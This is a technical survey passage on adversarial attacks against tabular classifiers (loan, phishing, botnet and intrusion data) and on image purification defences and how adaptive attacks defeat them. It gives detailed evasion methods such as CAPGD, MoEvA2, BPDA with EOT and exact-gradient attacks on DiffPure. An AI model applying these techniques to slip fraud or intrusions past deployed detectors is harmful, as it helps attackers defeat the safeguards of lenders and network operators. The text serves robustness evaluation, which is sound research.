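Penalties work poorly for equalities because a gradient step almost never satisfies one exactly. In the loan example, an instalment of 250.30 is nearly right but still invalid. A repair operator solves this by setting the field on the left of the equation to the value of the right-hand side. It sets the instalment to 250 and then the ratio to 10%. The order of the rules matters because the published operator applies each rule only once per step. If the ratio rule came first, the operator would use the old instalment and leave the ratio at 12% until the next step.

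Some attacks project records onto the validity rules as well as the perturbation budget, moving an invalid record to a nearby valid one. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, CaFA extracts rules from the data automatically, then finds a valid record with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. They note that such methods give strong guarantees only if the list of rules is sound and complete. A missing rule lets impossible records through, and a badly specified one can exclude possible records. Researchers wrote the rules by hand in 14 of the 19 studies that enforce relations explicitly.

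### CAPGD, step by step

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) has two stages, and the first is a gradient attack called CAPGD, for constrained adaptive PGD. It works as follows:

1. Start once from the original record and once from a random point inside the budget. The random start reduces the risk of getting stuck among invalid records.
2. Take a step up the gradient of the combined loss and project the result onto the budget. Call this point $z$. The step size begins at $2\varepsilon$.
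3. Mix this step with the previous movement, which gives the attack momentum, and then project ($P$) and repair ($R$) the result:

$$x^{k+1}=R\left(P\left(x^k+0.75\,(z-x^k)+0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\right)\right)$$

4. Keep the version with the highest combined loss so far.
5. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has stalled since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.

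CPGD, the predecessor of CAPGD, used the same kind of penalties but shrank its steps on a fixed schedule. With the ten iterations used in the experiment, the published formula gives steps of $0.1\varepsilon$, $0.01\varepsilon$, $0.001\varepsilon$ and so on. If the attack scales each gradient to length one, as is usual for an L2 budget, CPGD can move only about 11% of the distance the budget allows. Its poor results below may therefore be due more to its settings than to the penalties.

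### Evolutionary search on the records that remain

The second stage is MoEvA2 (also written MOEVA), a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered copies of one record, combines and mutates them to produce new copies, and selects the best for the next generation. It treats fooling the model, staying close to the original and obeying the rules as separate goals. An earlier version for credit scoring, CoEvA2, also counted the overdraft the attacker gained, but Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the weight on each goal had to be tuned by hand.

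MoEvA2 needs only the model's outputs, so zero gradients and difficult validity rules don't stop it. But it is slow. In the experiment, it generated 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, or about 10,000 for every record it attacked.

CAA skips records that the model already misclassifies and runs CAPGD on the rest, because CAPGD needs less computation than MoEvA2. It accepts a result only if the record is valid, misclassified and within the budget. It then runs MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed.

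### Accuracy before and after CAA

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* tests the method on four datasets:

- URL has 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing, with 63 fields and 14 rules that tie fields together.
- LCLD has 1.2 million loans from the lender Lending Club, with 28 fields and ten such rules, seven of them non-linear.
- CTU has 198,128 records of network traffic, 0.7% of them from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), with 756 fields and 360 rules.
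- WIDS has 91,713 intensive-care patients, with 186 fields and 30 rules.

The researchers trained five kinds of neural network on each dataset. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weighs inputs against each other. RLN regularises each weight separately, STG learns which fields to ignore, and VIME first learns to fill in hidden values.

They attacked only the class that someone would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or loans the model would reject, with an L2 budget of 0.5. The figures are therefore accuracy on that class alone, and an invalid record counts as a failed attack. The motive is hard to see for WIDS, where the class is patients who died. Each cell gives accuracy before and after CAA, in percent.

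| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.6 → 8.9 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |
| LCLD | 69.5 → 7.9 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 67.4 → 0.4 |
| CTU | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 94.0 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 96.1 → 0.0 |
| WIDS | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 77.6 → 63.8 | 79.7 → 5.3 |

None of these models had been trained to resist attacks, and such training makes some of them much more robust. Even so, models with similar accuracy on clean records can differ greatly under attack. On LCLD, STG and TabNet differ by one point on clean records, but STG is 53 points more accurate under attack. A lender who compared them only on clean records would have no reason to prefer STG.

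The older gradient attacks, CPGD and LowProFool, rarely succeeded. Across all datasets and models, CPGD broke 132 records and LowProFool broke three. CAPGD broke all of these and 6,597 more. In tests by Ballet and colleagues, LowProFool had changed most decisions on Lending Club data, with an average change well below the budget of 0.5, but on LCLD it lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The two experiments used different fields and models, but the most likely explanation is that LCLD has 19 fields the attacker can't change and ten rules between fields, and LowProFool was not designed to respect either.

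If the researchers measured distance on plain one-hot inputs, changing one category moved a record by 1.41, which was more than the budget allowed, so the results describe attacks on numerical fields only.

### What each stage adds

| Dataset and model | CAPGD alone | MoEvA2 alone | CAA | Seconds: CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, RLN | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1 | 50 | 10 |
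| LCLD, VIME | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 1 | 49 | 13 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 5 | 124 | 83 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 5 | 77 | 25 |
| URL, STG | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 2 | 90 | 73 |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7 | 157 | 182 |

The percentages are accuracy after the attack. Neither of CAA's two stages, CAPGD and MoEvA2, is stronger everywhere. In a comparison that also included BF*, an older graph-search attack, only CAPGD broke 477 of the records, only MoEvA2 broke another 953, and only BF* broke another five. CAA was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone, because CAPGD handled the easy records first. On CTU, CAA took 8% to 16% longer than MoEvA2 alone because CAPGD broke no records there. BF* took almost three hours to attack TabNet on WIDS, while CAA took 25 seconds.

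The researchers also removed parts of CAPGD one at a time. Without the adaptive step size, TabNet's accuracy on WIDS after the attack was 42.3% instead of 10.2%. Removing the repair operator made a clear difference only on LCLD, where TabNet's accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4%.

### Why the gradient attack failed on botnet records

CAPGD failed on every CTU record for all five models, but MoEvA2 cut TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. To find out why, the researchers ran tests with only some of the 360 rules. The full set contains 34 rules that limit packets to 1,500 bytes, 324 rules of the form $A\le B$ (a minimum can't exceed a maximum, for example), and two equalities that each involve 90 fields, one for packets sent and the other for packets received.

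CAPGD reduced VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to zero when only the packet-size rules were enforced, but did not reduce it when only one of the equalities was enforced. The published repair operator may explain this, because it fixes an equality only when a single field stands on the left. These equalities have a sum on each side, so the operator skips them and the attack relies on the penalty, which rarely produces exact equality. An attacker could rewrite the rule with one field on the left, but that wouldn't be enough for CTU's full set of rules, because the 324 inequalities alone also stopped CAPGD almost completely.

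RLN's accuracy also depended on how long the attack searched. It was 94.0% after 100 generations of MoEvA2, the default setting, but fell to 24.1% after 200 and zero after 1,000, so testing only at the default would have made the model look robust.

TabTransformer and STG were still at least 95% accurate after 1,000 generations. STG also stayed at 95.3% when only the packet-size rules applied, so the rules don't explain its resistance. It may rely on fields that the attacker can't alter, which make up 324 of the 756.

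Searching for longer doesn't always make an attack more effective. On LCLD, CAA left TabTransformer with 7.9% accuracy after 100 generations but 10.5% after 1,000. The researchers suggest that MoEvA2 discarded successful records while balancing its objectives. With a population ten times as large, MoEvA2's success rate rose steadily, but it required 3.4 times as much computation.

### Attackers without gradients

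CAPGD needs the model's weights, which a fraudster rarely has. Simonetto and colleagues define ten scenarios that differ in what the attacker knows. The attacker may have the full model, may only be able to query it, or may have to train a substitute on the original training data, on part of that data or on other data from the same distribution. Each case has two versions, depending on whether the attacker knows the rules that relate the fields.

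An attacker who can only query the model has several image attacks to choose from. Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) estimates the gradient by changing each input slightly and watching the model's score:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}\approx\frac{s(x+h e_j)-s(x-h e_j)}{2h}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $h$ is a small number, and $e_j$ means that only input $j$ changes. Estimating one gradient for the 105 inputs of the Adult dataset takes 210 queries. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need only the predicted class. Both start from a record that the model misclassifies and move it towards the original along the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack tries random steps, while HopSkipJump uses queries near the boundary to estimate a good direction.

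In 2021, Cartella and colleagues adapted all three to fraud detection. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the changes:

- The attacks use a custom decision threshold. Fraud is rare, so a system might flag any payment with a fraud probability above 20%. An attack that assumed a 50% threshold would stop at 45% and wrongly report success.
- The attacks check field types strictly, so a whole-number field stays whole.
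- The measure of distance reflects the probability that a person will inspect each field. Changes are expensive in fields that investigators tend to check and cheap elsewhere.

The model of human inspection resembles the weights in LowProFool and has the same weakness if investigators look at combinations of fields. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* lists the method as handling numerical and categorical fields but not relations between them, so the method could lower a payment's amount without updating a running total that includes it.

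*Boundary on the Table* presents a newer attack that needs only labels. It ranks fields by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each field contributes to a prediction, and changes the influential ones until the label flips. It then repeatedly halves the gap between the last unflipped record and the first flipped one. Next, it moves fields back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each change only if the label stays flipped. The paper tests eight models on five datasets, including credit-card approval, and reports that 95.4% to 100% of attacks produced the class the attacker wanted. On the credit-card data, the rate was 95.8% for XGBoost and 96.1% for CatBoost, both of which combine many decision trees.

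Two of the five datasets, Balance-Scale and TicTacToe, make the results look better than they are. In Balance-Scale, the fields give the weights and distances on both arms of a scale, and the class is which way it tips. In TicTacToe, the fields give the final board, and the class is whether one player won. Because the fields completely determine the true class, an attack that changes them enough will often produce a record whose new label is correct. The reported 100% success on both datasets is therefore weak evidence of classifier errors. The credit-card results have less of this problem, but the paper doesn't report the size of the changes or the accuracy after the attack.

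The claim that the attack needs few queries is also uncertain. The paper counts iterations, with a maximum of ten, and one iteration can involve several queries. Estimating SHAP values normally takes many more queries. A bank that blocks a card after a few refusals would stop both this attack and MoEvA2 long before they finished.

### Tree ensembles and masked gradients

Tree ensembles remain among the best models for tables but have no useful gradient, so attacks that need only outputs are important for testing them. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* also tests tree ensembles, using only the search stage of CAA. On LCLD, this cut XGBoost's accuracy from 68.3% to 9.1% and a random forest's from 64.3% to 22.3%. Reusing the most effective set of adversarial records made for the neural networks cut the random forest's accuracy to 5.3%, so the direct search had missed many possible successful attacks.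 On CTU, reused records hardly affected either model.

ZOO can fail on decision trees, as other gradient methods do, because its small test changes may not cross a split. Label-based attacks avoid this by taking larger steps and searching for where the decision changes.

The same property makes these attacks a useful check for gradient masking, which rounding or random steps in a purifier or detector can cause. If a white-box gradient attack fails while a query attack with the same budget succeeds, the gradients caused the failure. TabNet on CTU shows this pattern, although the validity rules caused it rather than a defence. A failed query attack is weaker evidence, because the attacker may have run out of queries.

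### Impossible records in AURORA

Silva and colleagues used AURORA to compare attacks with and without validity checks. They attacked a CatBoost classifier that detects network intrusions from two numerical fields and two categorical ones, connection protocol and state. It classified 99.3% of 1,000 test records correctly. The constrained versions of the attacks round whole-number fields and set the largest category input to 1 and the others to 0. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, instead changes numbers within observed ranges and uses combinations of categories that occur in the data.

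| Attack | Predictions changed, no checks | The same, adjusted for realism | Predictions changed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 0.12% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 0.1% | 9.4% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A2PM | – | – | 89.2% |

Without validity checks, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into inputs that should be 0 or 1. It also activated too many categories. The connection-state field alone had more than 8,000 active values across 1,000 records, when each record should have one. Its raw success rate was almost twice that of the constrained version, so ignoring validity made the model look weaker than it was.

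AURORA's overall score can mislead in the opposite direction. The score is 100 minus the average of three rates: targeted success and changed predictions, both adjusted for realism, and the relative loss of accuracy. The model scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case under the constrained attacks and A2PM, but 83 and 73 under the unconstrained attacks. The adjustment discounts impossible records almost entirely, so a user who ran only unsuitable attacks would conclude that the model was robust.

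Most of that difference comes from A2PM, which appears only in the constrained set. Without it, the same formula gives the constrained attacks about 82 on average, almost the same as the unconstrained attacks, and 55 in the worst case. The experiment therefore shows the value of designing an attack for tables more clearly than the value of adding checks to an image attack.

AURORA applies its checks after an attack has finished, so rounding can undo a successful attack. The 42.9% for HopSkipJump is therefore probably lower than an attack with repairs at every step would reach. The checks cover categories and whole numbers but not relations between fields, so they would accept the loan of 9,000 with an instalment of 300.

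### Feasibility and defences across 53 studies

In the systematic review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 44 of the 53 studies considered to some extent whether their records were feasible, eight did not, and one left it to future work. A study could count among the 44 just by rounding a whole-number field. Of the 28 that dealt with relations between fields, 13 relied at least partly on implicit methods, mostly generative models that were expected, but not forced, to reproduce the relations. Generators with constraint layers can now enforce some of them.

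Fewer studies considered defences. While 19 tested a defended model, 15 only acknowledged that defences matter and 19 did neither. The review found public code for only 21 of the 61 attacks, which makes it harder for others to run the missing tests against defences.

Only one study tested a detector, which was for network intrusion. The detector combined three models that separately examined the fields an attacker can change directly, the fields that depend on those, and the fields that can't change.

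One study used validity rules as a defence. It added yes/no fields calculated from existing ones by exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Genuine records satisfy the added rules automatically, but an attacker who doesn't know about them will probably break some. An attacker who knows the rules can recalculate each new field after every change, as with the instalment in the loan example.

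## Image defences tested by attackers who knew them

Researchers built the first generative defences for images, and attackers who knew how they worked have been testing them since 2017. Defences for tabular data have no comparable record of testing, so the image results are the best precedent for what happens when someone deliberately attacks a generative defence.

An image is also a list of numbers to a classifier, one for each colour in each pixel. Most of the experiments use MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs). A budget of 8/255 means that an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

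### A purifier that projects onto a line

Suppose records have two scaled fields, $a$ and $b$, which are always equal in genuine records. The data manifold is then the line $b=a$. A purifier that has learned this moves every record to the nearest point on the line, which means replacing both fields with their average:

$$g(a,b)=\left(\tfrac{a+b}{2},\ \tfrac{a+b}{2}\right)$$

The classifier approves a record when its score, $3b-a-0.9$, is above zero. It approves genuine records when both fields are above 0.45. A genuine record at (0.40, 0.40) scores −0.10, so the classifier rejects it.

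An attacker who doesn't know about the purifier follows the classifier's gradient, (−1, 3). A change of (−0.012, 0.036) raises the score to 0.02, which would be enough for approval. But this change has a part along the line and a part that leaves it:

$$(-0.012,\ 0.036)=\underbrace{(0.012,\ 0.012)}_{\text{along the line}}+\underbrace{(-0.024,\ 0.024)}_{\text{off the line}}$$

The purifier removes only the part off the line. The record becomes (0.412, 0.412), which scores −0.076, and the classifier still rejects it.

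An attacker who knows about the purifier instead adds 0.051 to both fields, which makes the record (0.451, 0.451). The purifier leaves this record unchanged and the classifier approves it. A detector would also miss it, because the reconstruction error is zero.

The purifier provides some protection by raising the L2 size of the smallest successful change from 0.032 to 0.071. An attacker limited to a change of 0.05 would now fail, but one allowed 0.08 would still succeed. How much a purifier helps depends on the classifier. If this classifier's gradient already pointed along the line, the purifier would make no difference.

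### MagNet and its secret autoencoders

Meng and Chen (2017) argued in *MagNet* that adversarial images usually lie off the manifold of normal images. Their defence uses autoencoders trained only on normal images. A detector, meant to catch large changes, rejects any image with a high reconstruction error. Another version of the detector compares the classifier's probabilities for the image before and after reconstruction, since these should barely change for a normal image. Images that pass go through a reformer, another autoencoder meant to repair small changes, and the classifier sees only the rebuilt version.

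Meng and Chen's MagNet kept accuracy above 99% under nine of the ten attacks tried on MNIST when the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. They reported that an attacker who also knew the reformer's parameters could fool MagNet every time. To counter this, they trained several autoencoders and picked one at random for each image, which they reported raised accuracy from 0% to 80% against an attacker who didn't know which one was in use.

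Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested this claim without learning the secret parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for one small change that would get past all of them:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big)+d\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

The first term keeps the change to the image small. The loss $\ell$ falls as the classifier, applied to the output of reformer $R_j$, scores the attacker's chosen class higher relative to the others. The last term penalises any detector score $D_j$ above its threshold $\tau_j$. To leave a safety margin, the attackers also made their own detectors stricter than MagNet's, flagging 1% of normal images instead of 0.1%.

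The resulting images fooled the real MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The defence raised the average L2 change from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. As in the line example, it made the attacker change the images more but didn't stop the attack. The random choice of autoencoder added little protection because networks trained to rebuild the same kind of image tend to have the same weaknesses.

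*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that MagNet had failures even against attackers who didn't know about it and who limited the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a purifier whose generator learns to turn attacked images into clean ones. They included the generator in the attack's loss and succeeded every time. In one comparison, purification increased the attacked images' average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8. Exact projection onto a line never moves an altered record further from the genuine original, but a neural network that only approximates a projection may do so.

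### Defense-GAN and misleading gradients

*Defense-GAN* (2018) describes a purifier that uses a GAN's generator $G$. For each image $x$, it searches for the noise input whose output is closest:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

The search for $z^*$ takes $L$ gradient steps from each of $R$ random starting points, and the classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The defence relies on the generator being unable to reproduce the attacker's changes, since it has only learned to produce normal images. The paper claims consistent protection against black-box and white-box attacks on two image datasets, but warns that the defence depends on a well-trained GAN and that $L$ and $R$ may be hard to set without knowing the attack.

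A search like this is hard to attack with ordinary gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three ways a defence can cause gradient masking. It may contain steps with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may act randomly, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Or it may chain together so many steps that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

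Suppose the purifier in the line example also rounds its output to the nearest 0.02. A tiny change to the record then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But adding 0.051 to both fields still works, because the purifier rounds 0.451 up to 0.46. PGD would miss this easy attack, and the record would wrongly appear robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, but replaces its derivative with that of a smooth stand-in when working backwards. Purifiers should return something close to their input, so the usual stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged:

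$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\approx\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

If the defence is random, the attacker also uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several runs. With $K$ runs and random draws $\omega_k$, the attack follows

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x;\omega_k)),y\big)$$

Averaging the gradient over 20 independent runs reduces its random error by a factor of about 4.5. Without averaging, most of an attack's steps may follow noise.

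The researchers circumvented seven of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference. Defense-GAN resisted better than most, and their BPDA attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time on MNIST. They also found misclassified images among the generator's own outputs. A perfect search of those outputs would return these images unchanged, so the attack's failures were partly due to an imperfect search. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) adds that adversarial images produced by a generative model may defeat this kind of defence, since they contain no separate perturbation to remove.

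A later test of the same design found much lower accuracy under attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used BPDA and EOT to attack several purifiers for a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. With a purifier that searched a GAN's outputs for the image closest to the input, the classifier's accuracy was 97.8% on clean photographs and 10.8% under attack. With a purifier that used a VAE, accuracy fell from 99.4% to zero.

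BPDA can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In the line example without rounding, treating the purifier as if it did nothing gives the direction (−1, 3), which points mostly away from the line. An attack in that direction needs a change of 0.158 to succeed, while an attack along the line needs only 0.071. With a budget of 0.1, BPDA would therefore fail even though an attack using the exact gradient would succeed.

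### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model as the purifier. It first mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the attacked image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

The setting $t^*$ controls how much noise the defence adds. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, for example, the image keeps 95% of its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the result goes to the classifier.

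The noise is meant to mask the attacker's small changes while leaving the main content visible. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. But too much noise erases what the image shows, so the defender has to compromise on how much to add. The theorem is about whole distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular attacked image will be classified correctly.

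On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they reported 70.6% robust accuracy, against 65.2% for the best comparable adversarially trained classifier. This was a serious adaptive test, using AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with EOT over 20 runs and gradients that took the purifier into account.

The weak point was how Nie and colleagues computed the gradients. The chain rule needs the intermediate results from every denoising step, and storing them all takes too much memory. They instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. The accuracy of that gradient depends on the numerical solver.

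Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in few enough steps to differentiate directly. They used its gradients to attack the full purifier with PGD and EOT. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.8% under this attack, compared with 74.4% under the same kind of attack with adjoint gradients.

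Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, removed the need for a surrogate. Their method, gradient checkpointing, works like this:

1. Run the purifier and save only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Starting from the last step, recompute that step alone and find its gradient.
3. Combine it with the gradient so far, free the memory, and move to the step before.

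This gives the exact gradient for that run of the purifier. Memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps, but the computation takes about twice as long. The table shows how DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the tests improved. All the tests used the same budget.

| Attack | Gradients | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Purifier treated as doing nothing | 81.4% | Nie and colleagues |
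| AutoAttack with EOT | Adjoint method | 70.6% | Nie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | Shortened surrogate | 63.6% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with EOT | Shortened surrogate | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with EOT | Exact | 41.8% | Du and colleagues |

Each study tested about 510 images, but not the same ones, so differences of a few points between studies mean little. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues had reported 40.9% and 44.4% for two classifiers. Du and colleagues found 22% and 34%, though on only 100 images.

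### How weak tests mislead defenders

Lee and Kim found that two other defences, which their designers had tested with BPDA, had the same problem as DiffPure. Accuracy under attack fell from 75.6% to 24.1% for GDMP, a diffusion purifier, and from 47.2% to zero for DISCO, a network that predicts clean pixel colours.

GDMP also shows how a weak test can lead to a bad design. It guides the denoising to keep the result close to the input image. One version of this guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% and barely changed accuracy under BPDA, from 75.2% to 74.0%, so a defender who tested only with BPDA would naturally choose it. But under PGD with EOT and better gradients, its robust accuracy was 6.9%, compared with 38.4% for the unguided version. Keeping the result close to the input probably also preserves the attacker's changes.

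Du and colleagues found an even larger gap for a purifier based on an energy model, which gives likely images a low energy. The purifier takes 1,500 small, noisy steps towards lower energy. Because it already follows a gradient, an exact-gradient attack needs second derivatives, which are zero in the original model. They therefore retrained the model with smooth activation functions. The retrained version's robust accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% with exact gradients. They say an exact-gradient attack on the original would be no better than BPDA. The 54.9% first published for the original may therefore reflect masked gradients, but the experiment on the smooth version doesn't prove it.

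A test can also underestimate a defence. If a purifier is random, an attacker who checks the image after every step may get a wrong answer by luck and count it as a success. Du and colleagues checked DiffAttack, another attack on DiffPure, by purifying each finished image 50 times and combining the results. They measured a robust accuracy of 61.6%, compared with the 46.9% originally reported. When they purified each of 60 attacked images once, the result varied from 48% to 58% over three trials.

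### One purifier as a guide to another

These white-box tests assume that the attacker has the purifier itself. A company might hope to prevent such attacks by keeping its purifier private, as MagNet did with its choice of autoencoder.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 500 images with a budget of 4/255. The attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier in front of it, and could not query the complete system. They ran PGD with EOT against a stand-in, a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, and then tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers.

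| Purifier in use | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT | PGD through the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

Each percentage is the share of the 500 images that the system misclassified. ContrastDiff and SSNI are newer diffusion purifiers. The attack through the stand-in succeeded 79% of the time on average across all eight purifiers.

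An attack's success depended on the stand-in used to make it. Attacks made through a simple blurring filter worked well on other filters but succeeded less than 8% of the time against DiffPure. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attack built on a weak purifier relies on changes that a stronger one removes. They say BPDA did badly against most diffusion purifiers because these purifiers noticeably alter even clean images, so treating them as if they left images unchanged gives a poor gradient.

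Every system in the experiment used the same classifier, which the attacker knew. This was a big advantage. The experiment shows that hiding the purifier offers little protection, but not what would happen if the classifier were secret too.

### The robustness that survived

Carlini and Wagner's attack left MagNet with almost no robust accuracy, but DiffPure still classified about 42% of CIFAR-10 images correctly against exact gradients when each number in the image could change by up to 8/255. With an L2 budget of 0.5, Du and colleagues measured 77.7%, close to the 78.6% that Nie and colleagues had claimed. The difference between the two budgets makes sense if purification mainly raises the size of the change an attacker needs, because changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

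But better tests reversed the comparison with adversarial training. Lee and Kim found that a leading adversarially trained classifier had 66.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 19 points more than DiffPure with the same classifier architecture. Their own purifier, which repeats purification eight times and adds less noise in the early rounds, reached 55.8%, better than DiffPure but still below adversarial training. On ImageNet, it reached 42.2%, against 39.1% for the best adversarially trained model Lee and Kim tested. However, Du and colleagues did not test it with exact gradients, which sharply lowered DiffPure's ImageNet results.

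Lee and Kim found that putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered its robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with more noise. Nie and colleagues had earlier reported that DiffPure, a purifier of this kind, improved such a classifier. One likely reason for the drop is that the classifier was trained to handle small attacks on normal images, not the distortions that a purifier introduces.

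### From images to tables

None of these experiments used tabular data, so their lessons for tabular defences are inferences. The most direct lesson is that an attack used to test a defence needs to include the purifier or detector and have gradients good enough to find changes that get past it.

Exact gradients should take less computation for tables than for images. Exact gradients through DiffPure took Du and colleagues about 18 minutes per image, and a full CIFAR-10 experiment took nine days. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, whereas the four datasets used to test CAA have between 28 and 756 fields. Tabular purifiers can also be much smaller networks, so an ordinary graphics card could probably store every step without checkpointing. Computing time is therefore unlikely to justify testing a tabular purifier only with BPDA, or only with attacks on the bare classifier.

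Training substitute purifiers should take little compute for the same reason, but a real attacker may lack the data. A fraudster doesn't normally have a bank's customer records, whereas MNIST is public. The attacks on secret image purifiers might therefore work less well against a private tabular system.

Validity rules limit the changes an attacker can make, but they also rule out many changes that a purifier would have removed anyway. In the earlier loan example, a good purifier might correct the record in which only the amount changed, but it would have no obvious reason to change the valid one. An attacker who must obey the rules may therefore already be making the kind of change that purification misses. Some tabular attacks deliberately search for valid records of this kind.

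Fixed fields help the defender more clearly. In the line example, if the attacker can't change $a$, raising $b$ from 0.40 to just over 0.50 gets the record approved after purification but leaves it 0.071 from the line. A detector with a threshold of 0.05 would reject it, and any change small enough to pass the detector would be too small to get the record approved. The detector, the purifier and the fixed field together therefore stop an attack that the purifier alone would allow. Images have no real equivalent of a fixed field, because an attacker can normally change any pixel.

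Categories and whole numbers make the test results harder to interpret. A purifier for tables must finish by choosing one category and rounding some values, and both steps mask gradients. Adding and removing noise may also be random, for categories as well as numbers. A good test would therefore use a smooth stand-in for the rounding, exact gradients for the rest, and EOT for the randomness. It would also run a gradient-free search, such as MoEvA2, against the complete system. This matters for the diffusion purifiers researchers have since built for network records.

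Purification can also harm genuine records. On the CIFAR-10 images used by Du and colleagues, a single pass through DiffPure lowered the classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 88.8%. Slightly changing a photograph's pixels usually doesn't change what it shows, but a purifier that lowers an honest loan applicant's income by 4,000 has changed a fact, and the lender may reject someone it should have approved.

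## Reconstruction-based detection in network intrusion systems

A detector flags suspicious records but, unlike a purifier, never alters them, so its errors are missed attacks and false alarms. Network intrusion detection systems, which watch traffic and alert staff to possible attacks, have used reconstruction error for detection since at least 2018. They turn traffic into tables with one row per packet or per flow (all the packets of one connection).

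A detector can look for malicious traffic, or for signs that someone altered a record to make another model misclassify it. An ordinary port scan, in which an intruder probes a machine for open services, is malicious but not adversarial. The scan also becomes adversarial if the intruder adjusts the packet timing to evade a detector. RePO, the main example here, looks for malicious traffic of any kind, while two later detectors look for adversarial alterations.

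### Rebuilding traffic from a quarter of its fields

An autoencoder trained only on benign traffic should rebuild benign records well and malicious ones badly. Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that this often fails, because a large enough network can learn to copy any input, including an attack. Their method, Reconstruction from Partial Observation (RePO), makes copying impossible by hiding a random 75% or so of the inputs. The network $F$ has to rebuild the whole record from what remains:

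$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\|F(x_i\odot r_i)-x_i\|_2^2$$

Here $r_i$ is a random mask of zeros and ones. The model is a denoising autoencoder in which the missing fields are the noise. Once trained, it scores each new record by the average squared error over all fields, both hidden and visible.

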